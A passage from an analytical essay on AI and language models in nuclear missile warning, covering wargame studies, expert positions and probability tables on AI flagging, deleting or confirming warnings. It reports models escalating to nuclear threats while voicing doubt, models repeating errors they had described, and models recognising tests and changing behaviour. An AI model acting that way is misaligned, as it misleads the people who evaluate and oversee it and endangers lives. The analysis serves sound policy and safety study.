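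Jensen and colleagues' questions gave models no way to ask for more information, which may be the most sensible response to a doubtful warning. Models could still refuse to answer, but they rarely did. GLM, the model that most often failed to give a valid answer, explicitly refused only five times in more than 47,000 attempts.

The researchers then repeated some questions with an added option, "None of the above". The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 answers on other topics, such as arms control. They mostly used it to combine the listed options or attach conditions, and rarely to say they couldn't judge. For 28 of the 40 alternatives they proposed, at least one expert reviewer matched the proposal to the answer the model usually gave anyway. The extra option therefore measured dissatisfaction with the choices more than uncertainty about the facts.

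In Payne's games, the models assessed their own abilities in writing on every turn. In one game, Claude warned that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and on the same turn moved to threatening a strategic nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 correctly described weaknesses in its own forecasting but kept making the same errors. In the open-ended games, it underestimated how aggressive its opponents would be. A written statement of doubt is therefore little use as a safeguard unless the software or the officer must act differently because of it.

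Nobody could fully check a model's calibration for nuclear warning, because there are no real attacks to test it against. Crews could compare its confidence with the confirmed identity of each day's launches, but this would show only whether it was calibrated for routine launches.

All of this evidence has another weakness. Researchers have found that some language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that their behaviour can change when they do. A crisis between invented superpowers is easy to recognise as a game, and nobody knows whether a model would be more cautious or more reckless in a real crisis.

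In missile warning, every nuclear attack in a model's training or testing would be simulated, so the model could learn that signs of a mass attack mean an exercise. That inference would have been correct in November 1979, when exercise data appeared on NORAD's live screens, but disastrous in a real attack. Human crews face a similar risk, since they have also seen mass attacks only in exercises, but officers know when an exercise is scheduled.

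### Where the specialists stand

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) lists Chyba, Johnson and Futter among the scholars who think that AI and autonomous systems make nuclear crises more dangerous. One of their arguments is that machines act so quickly that a conflict could escalate before people can step in. It contrasts them with Cox and Williams, and with Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, who argue that better warning could give leaders more time to think.

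The supporters' case is conditional. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues judged that machine learning was not mature enough to work without human control in nuclear operations. The technology has improved greatly since, but data on real attacks are still lacking. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries that fear losing their weapons to a first strike to accept more automation. Those countries also have the least time to check what an automated system reports, so the systems would probably spread first where mistakes are most dangerous.

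Lowther and McGiffin went much further in 2019 and called for an American equivalent of the Soviet Dead Hand. Their proposal is more about launching weapons than judging warnings, but automating the launch would remove some of the people who could doubt the warning. Schwartz and Horowitz found a motive for automating launches in surveys of British members of Parliament and the British public. Respondents tended to find a Russian nuclear threat more credible or effective if an automated system would carry it out, although the evidence was somewhat inconsistent. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems.

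Chatham House considers further automation inevitable and wants duty officers to be encouraged to question the systems they use. Jensen and colleagues oppose using language models to make nuclear decisions but expect that models may shape the information that reaches leaders. Public pledges of human control largely do not rule this out.

Podvig thinks the alarms of June 1980 show that keeping a person in the loop, the safeguard nearly everyone in this debate relies on, guarantees very little. If the screen had shown an assessment from a sophisticated AI system instead of random numbers, he suggests, calling NORAD might not have helped, because NORAD might not have known how the software had reached its conclusion. He suspects that the choice between old and new technology matters less than the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it.

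The repairs of 1980 partly support him. NORAD changed its system's design by adding a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, and Strategic Air Command changed its assumptions by adopting a new rule for alerting its crews. Neither change needed more sophisticated software. But technology still matters if it determines whether anyone can trace an error. An officer could check a wrong missile count against the sensor feed in seconds, whereas specialists could need weeks to trace the cause of a neural network's wrong assessment.

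### Adding doubt, removing a warning, confirming one

An AI system could flag a warning as doubtful but still show it to officers, remove the warning before they see it, or confirm that the attack is real. The evidence is much better for flagging doubtful warnings than for the other two roles.

Suppose an AI system examines cases in which two sensors agree. It labels 95% of real attacks "looks real" and 5% "doubtful". It also recognises half of the joint false alarms as doubtful, perhaps by using the position of the sun or a notice of a research launch. With the 2% common cause from the earlier example, the chance that an attack is real becomes:

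| Evidence | Peacetime | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Two sensors agree | 0.5% | 82% |
| Two sensors agree, AI label is "looks real" | 0.9% | 90% |
| Two sensors agree, AI label is "doubtful" | 0.05% | 32% |

Confirmation from an AI system adds little because the system reads much the same data as everyone else and accepts half of the false alarms. Officers might still treat it as a third independent source, and experiments on automation bias suggest they would then check less. An AI confirmation would be most dangerous if leaders relied on it instead of waiting for radar evidence.

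A "doubtful" label has a larger effect. In the earlier calculation, a country that had hidden submarines but stood to lose all its silos needed a 77% chance that an attack was real before launching made sense. The sensors alone put the probability above that threshold, and adding the "doubtful" label puts it far below.

Using the same label to delete warnings is much more drastic. In a crisis, the system would delete warnings that had nearly a one in three chance of being true. It would also raise the share of real attacks that never produced a warning from about 2% to about 7%. That increase is based on an assumed 5% error rate, which a clever attacker might make much higher. Software already removes sunlit clouds and other background, and it would be impractical to stop. But engineers have many examples of that background, and an AI system that could delete a corroborated warning would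 be making a far less familiar judgment.

The alarms of 1980 support using a simple automated check, such as a short program that compares missile counts with sensor readings, because an officer could verify its result at once. They give much less support to using a language model. If the model called a warning "doubtful" without giving a reason, the officer would have to trust one machine over another.

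Horowitz and colleagues suggest an even simpler way to leave room for doubt. Petrov's screen displayed a launch and a missile strike, although the satellite had detected only a flash. If the screen had shown "flash", he would have needed extra time to interpret it, but he would have known what the machine had measured and what it had only inferred.
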